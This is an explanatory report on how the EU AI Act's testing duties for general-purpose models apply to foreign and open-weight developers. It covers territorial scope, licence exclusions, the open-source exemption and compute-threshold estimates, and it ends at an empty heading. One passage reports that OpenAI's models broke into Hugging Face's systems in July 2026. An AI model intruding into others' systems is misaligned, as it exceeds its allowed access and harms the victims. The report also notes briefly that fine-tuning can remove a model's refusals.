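# Enforcing the EU's testing duties for general-purpose AI models against foreign and open-weight developers

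## What must developers of general-purpose models test, and who checks?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its rules concern AI systems, meaning finished applications such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Chapter V covers the general-purpose AI models that many of those applications run on. It requires developers of the most capable models to test them for dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks they find. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces this chapter through its AI Office and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The duties apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, including companies with no presence in the EU.

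### Models and their weights

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. The legal definition, in *Article 3* of the European Commission's online text of the Act, depends on whether a model "displays significant generality". This is hard to measure, so the Commission also uses a numerical indicator. According to its *General FAQ*, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset takes roughly that much computation, so the category includes many models far smaller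 than the best-known ones. Because the threshold is only an indicator, the category can exclude a narrow model above it and include a versatile one below it.

An AI model becomes an AI system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface, according to the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. For example, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. The difference matters for enforcement because national authorities supervise most systems, while the Commission alone supervises models.

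Training a model mostly produces a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model or change its behaviour by training it further.

Some developers keep a model's weights only on servers they own or rent, and customers send requests through a website or a programming interface. Because every request to such a hosted model passes through machines the developer controls, the developer can filter requests, watch for abuse, correct a fault for all customers at once, block an account or a whole country, or switch the model off.

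Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Each copy runs on somebody else's machine, so the developer cannot see what people ask of it and cannot update or delete it. A user with modest skill can also train away the developer's safeguards. Many companies sell access to a model through their own servers and also publish its weights. Their control over the hosted version does not extend to the downloaded copies.

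Recent EU legislation takes some account of this difference. The European Commission's procedural rules of July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), list access through an interface, access to the weights and access to the hosting infrastructure as separate things the Commission may demand for an evaluation. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the package of amendments to the AI Act known as the AI Omnibus, reflects the difference more clearly. According to its preamble, a new ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent may require providers "retaining effective control" through a platform or web interface to follow up reports of misuse. What counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the provider released the system, and the preamble names open-source releases as an example.

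The testing duties for the most capable models contain no such adjustment and apply in the same way whether a provider hosts the model or publishes its weights.

### Two tiers of duties

The duties fall on the provider: the company or person that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. *Article 53* of the European Commission's online text sets the lower tier, which applies to providers of all general-purpose models. They must:

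- keep technical documentation on the model, covering how they trained and tested it and what their evaluations found, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rightholders who have opted out of text and data mining;
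- publish a summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Of the duties in Article 53, only the documentation duty concerns testing. A provider must record what it tested and the results, but Article 53 does not require it to test for any particular danger. Providers of free and open-source models are mostly exempt from the first two duties, so the developer of an ordinary open-source model does not have to keep even that record.

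The obligation to test applies to the upper tier of general-purpose models, those with systemic risk. These are models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the indicator for a general-purpose model. In the Act, "systemic risk" means a risk specific to such capabilities that could do damage across the EU and spread through the many products built on one model. The European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and other radioactive hazards, cyberattacks, AI that escapes human control, large-scale manipulation of people, and damage to fundamental rights.

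Under *Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Act, providers of these models have four further duties. (The institute is a nonprofit that works on AI risk and runs a widely used website on the law.)

They must evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers act as attackers. Testers might try to get weapon-making instructions from a model that normally refuses, or have it try to break into a computer network, and they record how far they get. The purpose, in the article's wording, is to identify and mitigate systemic risks, so a provider that tests well but does not act on the results has not complied.

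They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether these come from the model's development, release or use. The duty to cover use is demanding for open-weight developers because it includes what strangers do with copies on their own machines, possibly after removing the safeguards. A developer can affect that only through decisions it makes before publication.

The third duty is to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A company that hosts its model can search its logs for such incidents, but one that published the weights will usually learn of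 them from the news or from the victims.

Finally, providers must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The European Commission lists theft as one of the dangers this duty addresses. The duty fits a hosted model well. Once a developer publishes the weights online, there is nothing left to steal, but the duty still makes sense before release.

Article 55 does not list specific tests or set a score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. A provider could read "state of the art" broadly or narrowly, and two competent laboratories might well disagree about which dangers need extensive work. The Code of Practice exists largely to provide the detail that Article 55 leaves out.

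### What signing the Code of Practice does

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 turns the duties of Articles 53 and 55 into specific measures. Its safety and security chapter covers systemic-risk models. According to the European Commission, it has providers consider, among other things, how autonomously a model can act and what happens when people use it as an agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself.

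A provider may rely on the Code to show that it meets its duties until a European harmonised standard (a technical standard the Commission has requested from the EU's standards bodies) becomes available. A provider that does not adhere to the Code has the same duties but must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

The Commission could still find a company that has signed the Code in breach of Article 55. Compliance with a harmonised standard would bring a presumption of conformity, meaning the law would assume, until someone showed otherwise, that the provider had met the duties the standard covers. The preamble to the AI Omnibus states that codes of practice bring no such presumption. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code by a formal legal act, and left it to publish an assessment of whether the Code is adequate.

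Signing the Code has practical advantages. In guidelines quoted by the Future of Life Institute, the Commission promises signatories "increased trust" and says it will focus its enforcement on whether they keep to the Code. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, writes that companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. The Commission also takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount of a fine. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories. In May 2026, Christoph named Meta as the most prominent large developer that had not signed.

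This gives a company a reasonable incentive if it expects to deal with EU regulators for years, but only a weak one if it does not intend to answer their letters.

### Who checks

The provider tests its own model first. Under the Act, a developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a general-purpose model, but the developer of a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the computing threshold. The AI Office then checks whether the provider has done the required testing.

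The Commission has exclusive power to supervise and enforce Chapter V. The AI Office is part of the Commission and has no separate legal identity, and the Act's references to the Office mean the Commission. This is unusually centralised by EU standards. National data protection authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, and Christoph argues that a single enforcer avoids the uneven application that has slowed that law down. Christoph is less optimistic about capacity, describing the unit for systemic-risk models as small and citing a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for the supervision of general-purpose models by 2030.

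Others can prompt the Office to act. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can send it a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, according to the Future of Life Institute. Businesses that build on a model can file complaints against its provider, and national market surveillance authorities can ask the Commission to step in when they need help with their own cases.

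The European Commission's online text of the Act sets out four powers:

- Under *Article 91*, the Commission can request the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any other information it needs to judge whether a provider complies.
- Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model, with independent experts if it wishes, and the Commission can request access to the model for that purpose.
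- Under *Article 93*, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, mitigate a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules or refuses a request, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under the first three articles, the Commission can request documents, access or a withdrawal, but the provider has to act. Much of the pressure to comply comes from the fourth article, under which a provider that refuses risks a fine.

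*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a European Commission page explaining the change of August 2026, describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the Office's "first tool of choice", with the formal powers kept for cases where dialogue is not enough.

The AI Omnibus gave the Office further powers, including the power to enter a company's premises in the EU and examine its books. These powers apply to certain AI systems, chiefly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those within very large online platforms and search engines. The Office could use them in a case about a developer's chatbot, but its powers to supervise the underlying model still come from Articles 91 to 93.

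### The timetable

Under Article 113 of the *EU AI Act*, the duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them, including fines, took effect only on 2 August 2026. During the year between, the Office collected information, held its dialogues and promised to treat signatories who had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

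Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The first year of enforcement therefore centres on newer models. The law firm WSGR advises providers to work out which of their models predate the August 2025 cutoff and to document their reasoning.

The AI Omnibus caused some confusion about these dates because it postponed other parts of the Act. The main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices, moved to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Parliament and Council amended the two articles that contain the Act's timetable but didn't change the dates for general-purpose models.

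### Two difficulties

This arrangement relies on the provider at nearly every step. The provider runs the tests and writes them up, opens the model to the Commission's experts, takes it off the market if necessary, and pays any fine for breaking the rules. A company with offices, customers and bank accounts in the EU has strong reasons to do all this. A developer in China with none of those things could ignore a request, and the Commission would then have to find a way to collect a fine abroad.

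Open weights limit a recall even when the developer cooperates. Suppose an evaluation finds a serious danger a few months after a model's release, and the developer immediately agrees to recall it. The developer can take down its download page and shut off its own servers, but it cannot reach the copies that other people have already made.

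## When does a model made outside the EU fall under the rules?

Article 2(1)(a) of the AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, whether "established or located within the Union or in a third country". The AI Omnibus changed other parts of that article in July 2026 but did not change this rule, as the marked-up text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* shows. It is less clear when a company has placed a model on the EU market, especially if it only published files online and never dealt with a European customer.

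The Act reaches further for AI systems than for models, because Article 2(1)(c) also covers foreign providers of systems whose output is used in the EU. Slaughter and May's 2026 briefing *The EU AI Act* warns that a single piece of AI-generated content made in India and shared on social media in the EU could be enough. But the provision mentions only systems, so a foreign model's developer does not come under Chapter V merely because text from the model reaches the EU.

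### Placing a model on the market

A developer becomes a provider by placing its model on the market, which Article 3 defines as making the model available in the EU for the first time. Article 3 also defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays.

The Act's preamble lists software libraries, programming interfaces, direct downloads and physical copies as ways to place a model on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add cloud services, copies installed on a customer's own machines, website chatbots and mobile apps.

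The Commission also counts a model that no outsider can use if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) takes up this question after a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that runs a large public site for AI models. According to OpenAI's report, the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a model used only for experiments in California probably stays outside the Act. The Act probably covers a model that answers support requests from European subscribers, even if nobody outside the company can access it.

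### Uploading weights to a public site

Suppose a company in China trains a model and uploads the weights to Hugging Face. The Commission gives nearly the same example, a first upload to a public repository "for direct download on the Union market". The company that developed and uploaded the model is the provider, not the site that hosts it. When several organisations develop a model together, the provider is usually whoever coordinates them.

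The company could object that it offered the model to the whole world and did not target Europe. The guidelines refer readers to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product law, for the general meaning of placing on the market. According to two law-firm summaries of the handbook, Cooley's *The New Blue* (2022) and CMS's *2022 Blue Guide*, an online offer counts if it targets end users in the EU. A page in Chinese on a Chinese repository, from a company with no European business, might not meet that test. The objection is much weaker for a page in English on Hugging Face, and weaker still if the developer advertises the model's ability in German or sells cloud services to European companies.

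It is also unclear how well a test written for shops applies to downloads. Cooley reports that when a foreign seller's product physically reaches a buyer in the EU, the Blue Guide treats this as irrefutable confirmation that the product is on the EU market. The Commission could argue that a completed download in Lyon is equivalent. The developer could answer that it took no part in the delivery and did not know about it. The Commission's example of a public repository does not mention targeting, which suggests that the Commission would require little evidence of it.

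### Is a free release a commercial activity?

The definition includes supply free of charge, so a developer cannot show that its activity is non-commercial merely by charging nothing. The words "commercial activity" must still exclude something, so a free release is covered only if it has some connection with business.

The Act's structure makes it hard to exclude free releases as a category. Article 53(2) relieves providers of free and open-source models of some duties, and that relief would have almost no purpose if a model given away for free did not count as placed on the market. The legislators also wrote a broader exemption in Article 2(12), which takes most free and open-source AI *systems* out of the whole Act, but they did not extend it to models.

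For most large developers the connection with business is easy to show. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, released its Hy3 language model on 6 July 2026. Willison (2026) reports in *tencent/Hy3* that anyone could download the weights, and that the model was free to use until 21 July on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. IT Brief UK reports that paid access there starts at about $0.13 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $0.53 per million output tokens. When Tencent announced the model's worldwide availability, the head of Tencent Cloud International presented it as a model businesses could build on using Tencent's infrastructure. A free release that brings customers to a paid service looks commercial on any ordinary reading.

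The argument is stronger for a university group or a hobbyist. Cooley notes that earlier versions of the Blue Guide generally did not treat sales between private individuals as commercial. Article 2(6) also excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The Commission seems to accept the general point. Its draft guidelines set the threshold for a general-purpose model at 10^22 operations, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes, and the final version raised this to 10^23. In a footnote, the Commission explains that several of the small models behind the draft figure came from academic groups and research nonprofits, and that it considered these models unrepresentative of those the Act should cover.

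Few universities can afford to train a model with 10^25 operations, so this gap matters little for the testing duties at present. The difficult cases would be a state-funded institute, or a young company that gives its model away and has nothing to sell yet. Such a company may be publishing the model to attract investors, and the Act does not settle whether that counts as commercial activity.

### Supplying a company outside the EU

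Now suppose the Chinese developer licenses its model to a firm in Singapore, which builds the model into a translation app and sells the app in Spain. The developer itself has supplied nothing in the EU. If it had supplied the model to a Spanish firm instead, it would have placed the model on the EU market.

According to the Commission's guidelines, a model reaches the EU market when an app built on it does, and the developer is normally the model's provider. The Commission's stated reason is that all general-purpose models used in the EU should comply with the Act. Without such a rule, a developer could avoid its duties by selling only through intermediaries outside the EU.

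The wording of the Act only partly supports this reading. According to the preamble, the rules for models also apply when a model forms part of a system, but that does not settle who placed the model on the market. Under Article 3, a provider is someone who both develops the model and places it on the market. In this example, the Singaporean firm decided to sell in Spain, and the developer may not have known.

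The guidelines bind neither developers nor courts. The European Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but says it will base its own enforcement on the guidelines. *EU's new Blue Guide*, a commentary by another law firm, Noerr, criticises the Commission for sometimes stretching legal definitions beyond their wording and calling this interpretation. A developer fined over the translation app would have a reasonable case for making the same complaint.

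### Licences that exclude the EU

Under the guidelines, a developer is not the provider of a model if it has excluded the model's distribution and use on the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover building the model into systems meant for the EU. If a downstream company still places a system containing the model on the EU market, or puts it into service there, that company becomes the model's provider.

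The licence that Tencent (2025) attached to its image model HunyuanImage 3.0 is close to a textbook example of how to exclude the EU. It opens by stating, in capital letters, that the agreement does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Users may distribute the model, and products that contain it, only outside these places. Any use of the model or its output within them is "unlicensed and unauthorized".

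Meta's terms for its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, look similar but still let the models reach the EU market inside other companies' products. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* grants no rights to these models to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there, but this restriction does not apply to end users of products that contain the models. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that a company based elsewhere may build such a product, have developers in its EU office work on it, and distribute it in the EU. On the Commission's reading, Meta would remain the provider once one of those products went on sale in the EU, although it has until August 2027 to comply for any model it placed on the market before August 2025.

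According to *Meta Withholds Models From Europe*, Meta said when it released Llama 3.1 that it would withhold future multimodal models from the EU because of the region's privacy laws. Meta did not design this restriction to avoid the AI Act.

Both companies have since published models without these limits. Tencent released Hy3 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence with no territorial restriction. According to VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size*, the April preview version had geographical limits that held back adoption. In *Thank you for the model and the license change!*, a post on the model's discussion page, an EU user, ilintar, thanked Tencent for listening to feedback. Meta released Muse Glimmer, a multimodal model with 30 billion parameters, under the same licence in August 2026 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). It also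 plans to publish the weights of its larger Muse Spark 1.2 (Fortune, *Meta brandishes open source AI models again*, 2026). Under the Act, releases like these are ordinary uploads, and the developer is the provider.

It is unclear how much protection a clause like Tencent's gives. The guidelines describe the exception for models that a developer first supplies outside the EU, and a model that people in the EU can download is hard to describe that way. Slaughter and May, writing about AI systems, note that other Commission guidance suggests restrictions in usage terms may be insufficient. A developer that also blocked downloads from EU IP addresses would be in a stronger position. The clause's effect also depends on enforcement, and Tencent's licence sends all disputes to the courts of Hong Kong.

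Where the exclusion works, it moves the duties to a firm that builds a product on the developer's weights. That firm can test the model, but it cannot document how the developer trained it or summarise data it has never seen. For a systemic-risk model, it would also owe the full set of testing duties. It would be using the model without a licence as well, so a careful European company has two good reasons to choose a different one. The legal basis for moving the duties is also weak, because the Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model or has it developed, and the downstream firm has done neither.

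Through private copying, the excluded weights could circulate in the EU without anyone owing the duties of Article 55. A person in the EU who downloads the weights and runs them at home places nothing on the market. Someone who uploads an unchanged copy to another site did not develop the model and has not built it into a system, so neither the Act's definition nor the guidelines clearly make that person a provider.

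### Modifying someone else's model

People who download weights often train them further. The Act does not specify when this makes them the provider of a new model. The European Commission says they become one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator for such a change is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

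The guidelines include a rough formula for estimating that computation for many language models, which is six operations times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 50 trillion tokens, the original training took 6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^13, or about 3 × 10^25 operations, so it is presumed to be a systemic-risk model.

| Training on the 100-billion-parameter model | Tokens | Operations |
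|---|---|---|
| Original training | 50 trillion | 3 × 10^25 |
| Modifier becomes a provider (one third) | about 17 trillion | 10^25 |
| Same, if the modifier cannot know or estimate the original figure | about 5.6 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Further training on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens | 10 million | 6 × 10^18 |

The third row reflects a fallback rule for modifiers who cannot find out or estimate the original computation. They instead use a third of the legal threshold, which is 10^25 for a systemic-risk model and 10^23 for any other. In this example, the modifier would reach the limit sooner because the developer had kept its figures secret.

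The duties of a modifier who crosses the threshold depend on the original model. If the original was not a systemic-risk model, the duties cover only the modification, and include documenting the changes and summarizing the new training data. If it was, the modified model is also presumed to be a systemic-risk model, so the modifier must notify the Commission and carry out the tests and risk reduction that Article 55 requires.

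The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet its one-third threshold, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". The last row of the table describes the kind of small training run that can teach a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. That run would need to be more than a million times larger to reach the threshold.

The Commission might still be able to act against someone who strips the safeguards from a dangerous model, because the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly. The compute threshold is only an indicator of that, and a change in systemic risk is one of the listed grounds. But the Commission's FAQ says that developers who modify a model become providers "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original computation, and that most fine-tuning will not make them providers. A modifier who relied on that statement would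 have a good defence against a fine.

When a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation, it must count the computation used to generate any non-public training data toward the systemic-risk threshold. It need not count the computation used to train the stronger model. Slaughter and May point out that the new model can acquire many of the stronger model's abilities and still stay below the threshold. Its developer would then have only the lighter duties of Article 53, unless the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk.

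The original developer remains responsible for a model after small modifications. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by arguing that a developer cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change a model's risks. This implies that the developer can foresee the effects of smaller ones, including the removal of safeguards, and must account for them before publishing the weights. If the developer has validly excluded the EU, no one has this duty until somebody builds the model into a product for the European market.

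## What are open-weight developers excused from, and when does the excuse end?

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) of the AI Act exempt providers of free and open-source models from three duties. This open-source exemption never covers the testing duties in Article 55, because those apply only to systemic-risk models, and a model loses the exemption entirely once it falls into that class.

### What the exemption removes

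The provider of an exempt model does not have to keep technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities, or prepare information for businesses that build on the model. A provider based outside the EU also does not have to appoint an authorised representative, the person or firm in the EU that would deal with the AI Office on its behalf.

An exempt developer must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content because, according to the European Commission's guidelines, an open release does not necessarily reveal what data the developer used or how it complied with copyright law. The exemption covers documentation because, according to the Act's preamble, published weights and information about the architecture and usage already make a model highly transparent. The preamble also credits open models with supporting research and economic growth.

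The exemption from technical documentation makes enforcement harder. According to the European Commission's FAQ, that documentation covers the computational resources used in training, which largely determine whether a model counts as a systemic-risk model. A developer that considers itself exempt therefore does not have to keep the record that would show whether it is right. Under the guidelines, every provider should estimate its computation before training and monitor it afterwards, but the guidelines are not binding. The Commission can also request the computation figure under Article 91, although an exempt company outside the EU may have nobody in the EU to receive the request.

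### The licence test

To qualify, the licence must give people four rights. The European Commission interprets them as follows:

- Access means that anyone interested can obtain the model without paying. The developer may verify users for safety reasons if it does not unfairly discriminate between them, for example by country of origin.
- Use means that the developer will not charge for using the model or restrict its use through intellectual property rights. It may require users to credit it and to share the model on the same or comparable terms.
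- Modification means that anyone can alter the model without payment or other restrictions.
- Distribution means that recipients can pass on the model and their own versions of it, subject to limited conditions such as crediting the author.

A licence that withholds any of these rights fails the test. The Commission's examples of disqualifying terms include restricting use to non-commercial or research purposes, banning redistribution, requiring an extra licence for services above a certain number of users, and requiring a separate commercial licence for specific uses.

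The Commission allows restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided they are proportionate and do not single out particular groups. This is in tension with its statement that only attribution and share-alike terms may limit use. The Commission would probably accept a narrow ban on weapons development, but it might not accept a long list of prohibited uses that also protects the developer's business.

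Tencent's licence for HunyuanImage 3.0 forbids any use in the EU, so it does not meet the exemption's requirement that everyone have the right to use the model. If the exclusion is effective, Tencent is not the provider and needs no exemption. If the exclusion fails, Tencent must fulfil all the duties of Article 53.

The developer also must not monetise the model. The Commission interprets this broadly and counts, for example, a licence that is free for academics but charges businesses, or support that users must buy before they can get the model. Collecting personal data in return for access also counts, unless the developer uses the data strictly for the model's security and gains nothing commercially from it. Optional paid services don't count, so a company can sell access to its hosted version, or to a premium version with extra features, and keep the exemption as long as people can still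 download and use the open model freely.

Finally, the developer must publish the model's weights, along with information on its architecture and usage. The usage information must describe at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into a product.

### Kimi, DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, develops the Kimi models. The licence on its *Kimi-K3* page lets anyone use, change and sell copies of the model. But a company that offers language models as a service must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months.

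This closely matches two of the Commission's disqualifying examples, the separate licence for a specific use and the extra licence above a certain scale. The technology blog Interconnected calls the revenue threshold "comically low" and expects it to apply to almost every cloud platform that resells models. K3 therefore almost certainly fails the test, even though a student or a small firm can use it freely. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that Moonshot itself consistently calls the model "open weight" and avoids the term "open source".

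The licence for the earlier Kimi K2 is more borderline. Moonshot AI added one condition to the standard MIT licence: a product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K2" on its interface. Moonshot would probably win if an opponent objected that the condition depends on scale, because the Commission accepts conditions that ensure attribution and even the largest users don't need Moonshot's permission.

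DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have often used standard licences. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025, Z.ai used the same licence for GLM-4.5, and Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0. Both licences allow commercial use, modification and redistribution and require little beyond keeping the copyright and licence notices, so models released under them pass the licence test.

The test applies to each model separately, because a company can change its terms from one release to the next. According to the developer site BestHub, Alibaba offers Qwen 3.6-Plus only through a programming interface and has not published its weights, so the exemption cannot apply. The same site reports that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, describes the licence for its M2.7 model as "MIT-style" but requires written permission for commercial use, so that model fails the test too.

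If a model below the systemic-risk threshold fails the licence test, its provider loses the exemption from paperwork and from appointing a representative, but still has no duty to test for dangerous capabilities. Above the threshold, the provider has the same duties whatever the licence.

### How a model becomes a systemic-risk model

Under Article 51, a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if its training used more than 10^25 operations, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent.

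The two-week period for notifying the European Commission can begin before training does. Developers plan large training runs and reserve hardware in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before the main run begins and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The notification should give the estimate to two significant digits and explain how the developer calculated it.

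The early deadline is harder to apply to a company in China that has not yet decided whether to release its model in Europe. Because it has not placed the model on the market, it could argue that it is not yet a provider and owes no notification during training. It can no longer make that argument once it uploads the weights for download in the EU.

A provider owes the full set of duties from the moment its model meets the condition, even if the Commission has not issued a decision.

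### Estimating the training computation

The threshold is based on training computation, which depends on how many parameters the model uses to process each piece of text and how much text the developer trained it on. The total number of parameters therefore does not decide whether a model crosses the threshold, although news reports often treat a trillion-parameter model as obviously covered.

The Commission's formula multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, which processes the token, takes about two (a multiplication and an addition). The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about four.

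The Commission gives this formula for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Most of the largest Chinese models instead use a design called mixture of experts, which contains many separate blocks of parameters, the experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Kimi K3, for example, has 896 experts and selects 16 for each token, in addition to two that process every token.

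The Commission's more general method is to multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass. The experts that a token skips perform no operations on it, so the parameter figure in the formula should include only active parameters.

This makes a large difference. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

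6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is about a third of the threshold. If all 671 billion parameters were counted, the formula would give 6 × 10^25, well above it. A dense model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens comes to 1.2 × 10^25, so it exceeds the threshold despite being much smaller.

Kimi K2 is another large model below the compute threshold. According to *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), the model has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3.0 × 10^24 floating-point operations, a quarter of the figure for the dense model, which has a tenth as many parameters.

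The formula can also be used to calculate how much training data would bring each newer model to the threshold. The table uses parameter counts from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) for three DeepSeek models, from *GLM-5* (2026) for Z.ai's model, and from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens needed to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | about 128 trillion |
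| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 8 or 16 billion | at least 104 trillion |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | about 42 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | about 34 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | about 16 trillion |

For comparison, the Commission's annex includes two small models that their developers trained on 36 trillion tokens each. With that much data, the two Flash models would stay far below the 10^25 threshold and GLM-5 would reach 8.6 × 10^24. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be just above the threshold, so its classification could depend on training that the simple formula leaves out.

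### What else counts

All computation that contributes to a model's capabilities before release counts toward the threshold. The European Commission includes the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100.

Training later versions can also add to a model's compute total, because the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model, including updates after release. A developer that keeps improving an open-weight model could therefore cross the threshold with an update, which would end the model's exemption. After its original training, DeepSeek-V3 was about 6.7 × 10^24 operations below the threshold, roughly twice the amount already used.

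Failed experiments and exploratory research do not count toward the threshold if only the researchers' knowledge carries over to the model. This can exclude most of a company's computing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found that final training runs made up a minority of research and development computing at both MiniMax and Z.ai. A company's total spending on chips is therefore a poor guide to whether its model crosses the threshold.

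Instead of using the token formula, a provider can multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, Nvidia H100 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second run at half that speed, so 10,000 of them would reach 10^25 operations in a little over three weeks. Training with less precise numbers, a common way to save hardware, doesn't lower the figure, because every operation counts equally, whatever its precision.

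Either method only needs to be accurate to within 30%. That margin matters little for DeepSeek-V3, but it could matter for a model whose estimate falls just below the threshold.

### Is Kimi K3 above the line?

K3 is the clearest candidate among these models. The summary table on its model card lists details down to the vocabulary size but not the number of training tokens, so the calculation has to assume that number.

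If Moonshot had trained K3 on 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did K2, the main training run would have taken 9.7 × 10^24 operations, 3% below the threshold. At 36 trillion tokens, it would have taken about 2.2 × 10^25. These estimates exclude the computation used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. For K2, Moonshot synthesised training data on a large scale and then used reinforcement learning, which trains a model through trial and feedback. A similar effort for K3 would probably raise even the lower estimate above the threshold.

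Moonshot might have found a way to train K3 on much less data than K2. US export controls have kept Chinese developers from the most advanced chips, and Fortune (2026) quotes Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, as saying that the company did not have "the luxury to simply scale up compute". Such a reduction seems unlikely for a larger model that also handles images, but only Moonshot's own figures could settle the question.

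Digital Journal's *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build K3. Even if the accusation is true, it has little effect on the calculation, because under the Commission's rule on distillation K3's total could include only the computation used to generate answers from Anthropic's model, not the computation used to train that model.

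If K3 is above the threshold and Moonshot has placed it on the EU market, Moonshot must meet all the duties in Article 55. It published the weights in July 2026, so it cannot use the extra time the Act gives to models from before August 2025.

### Contesting the classification

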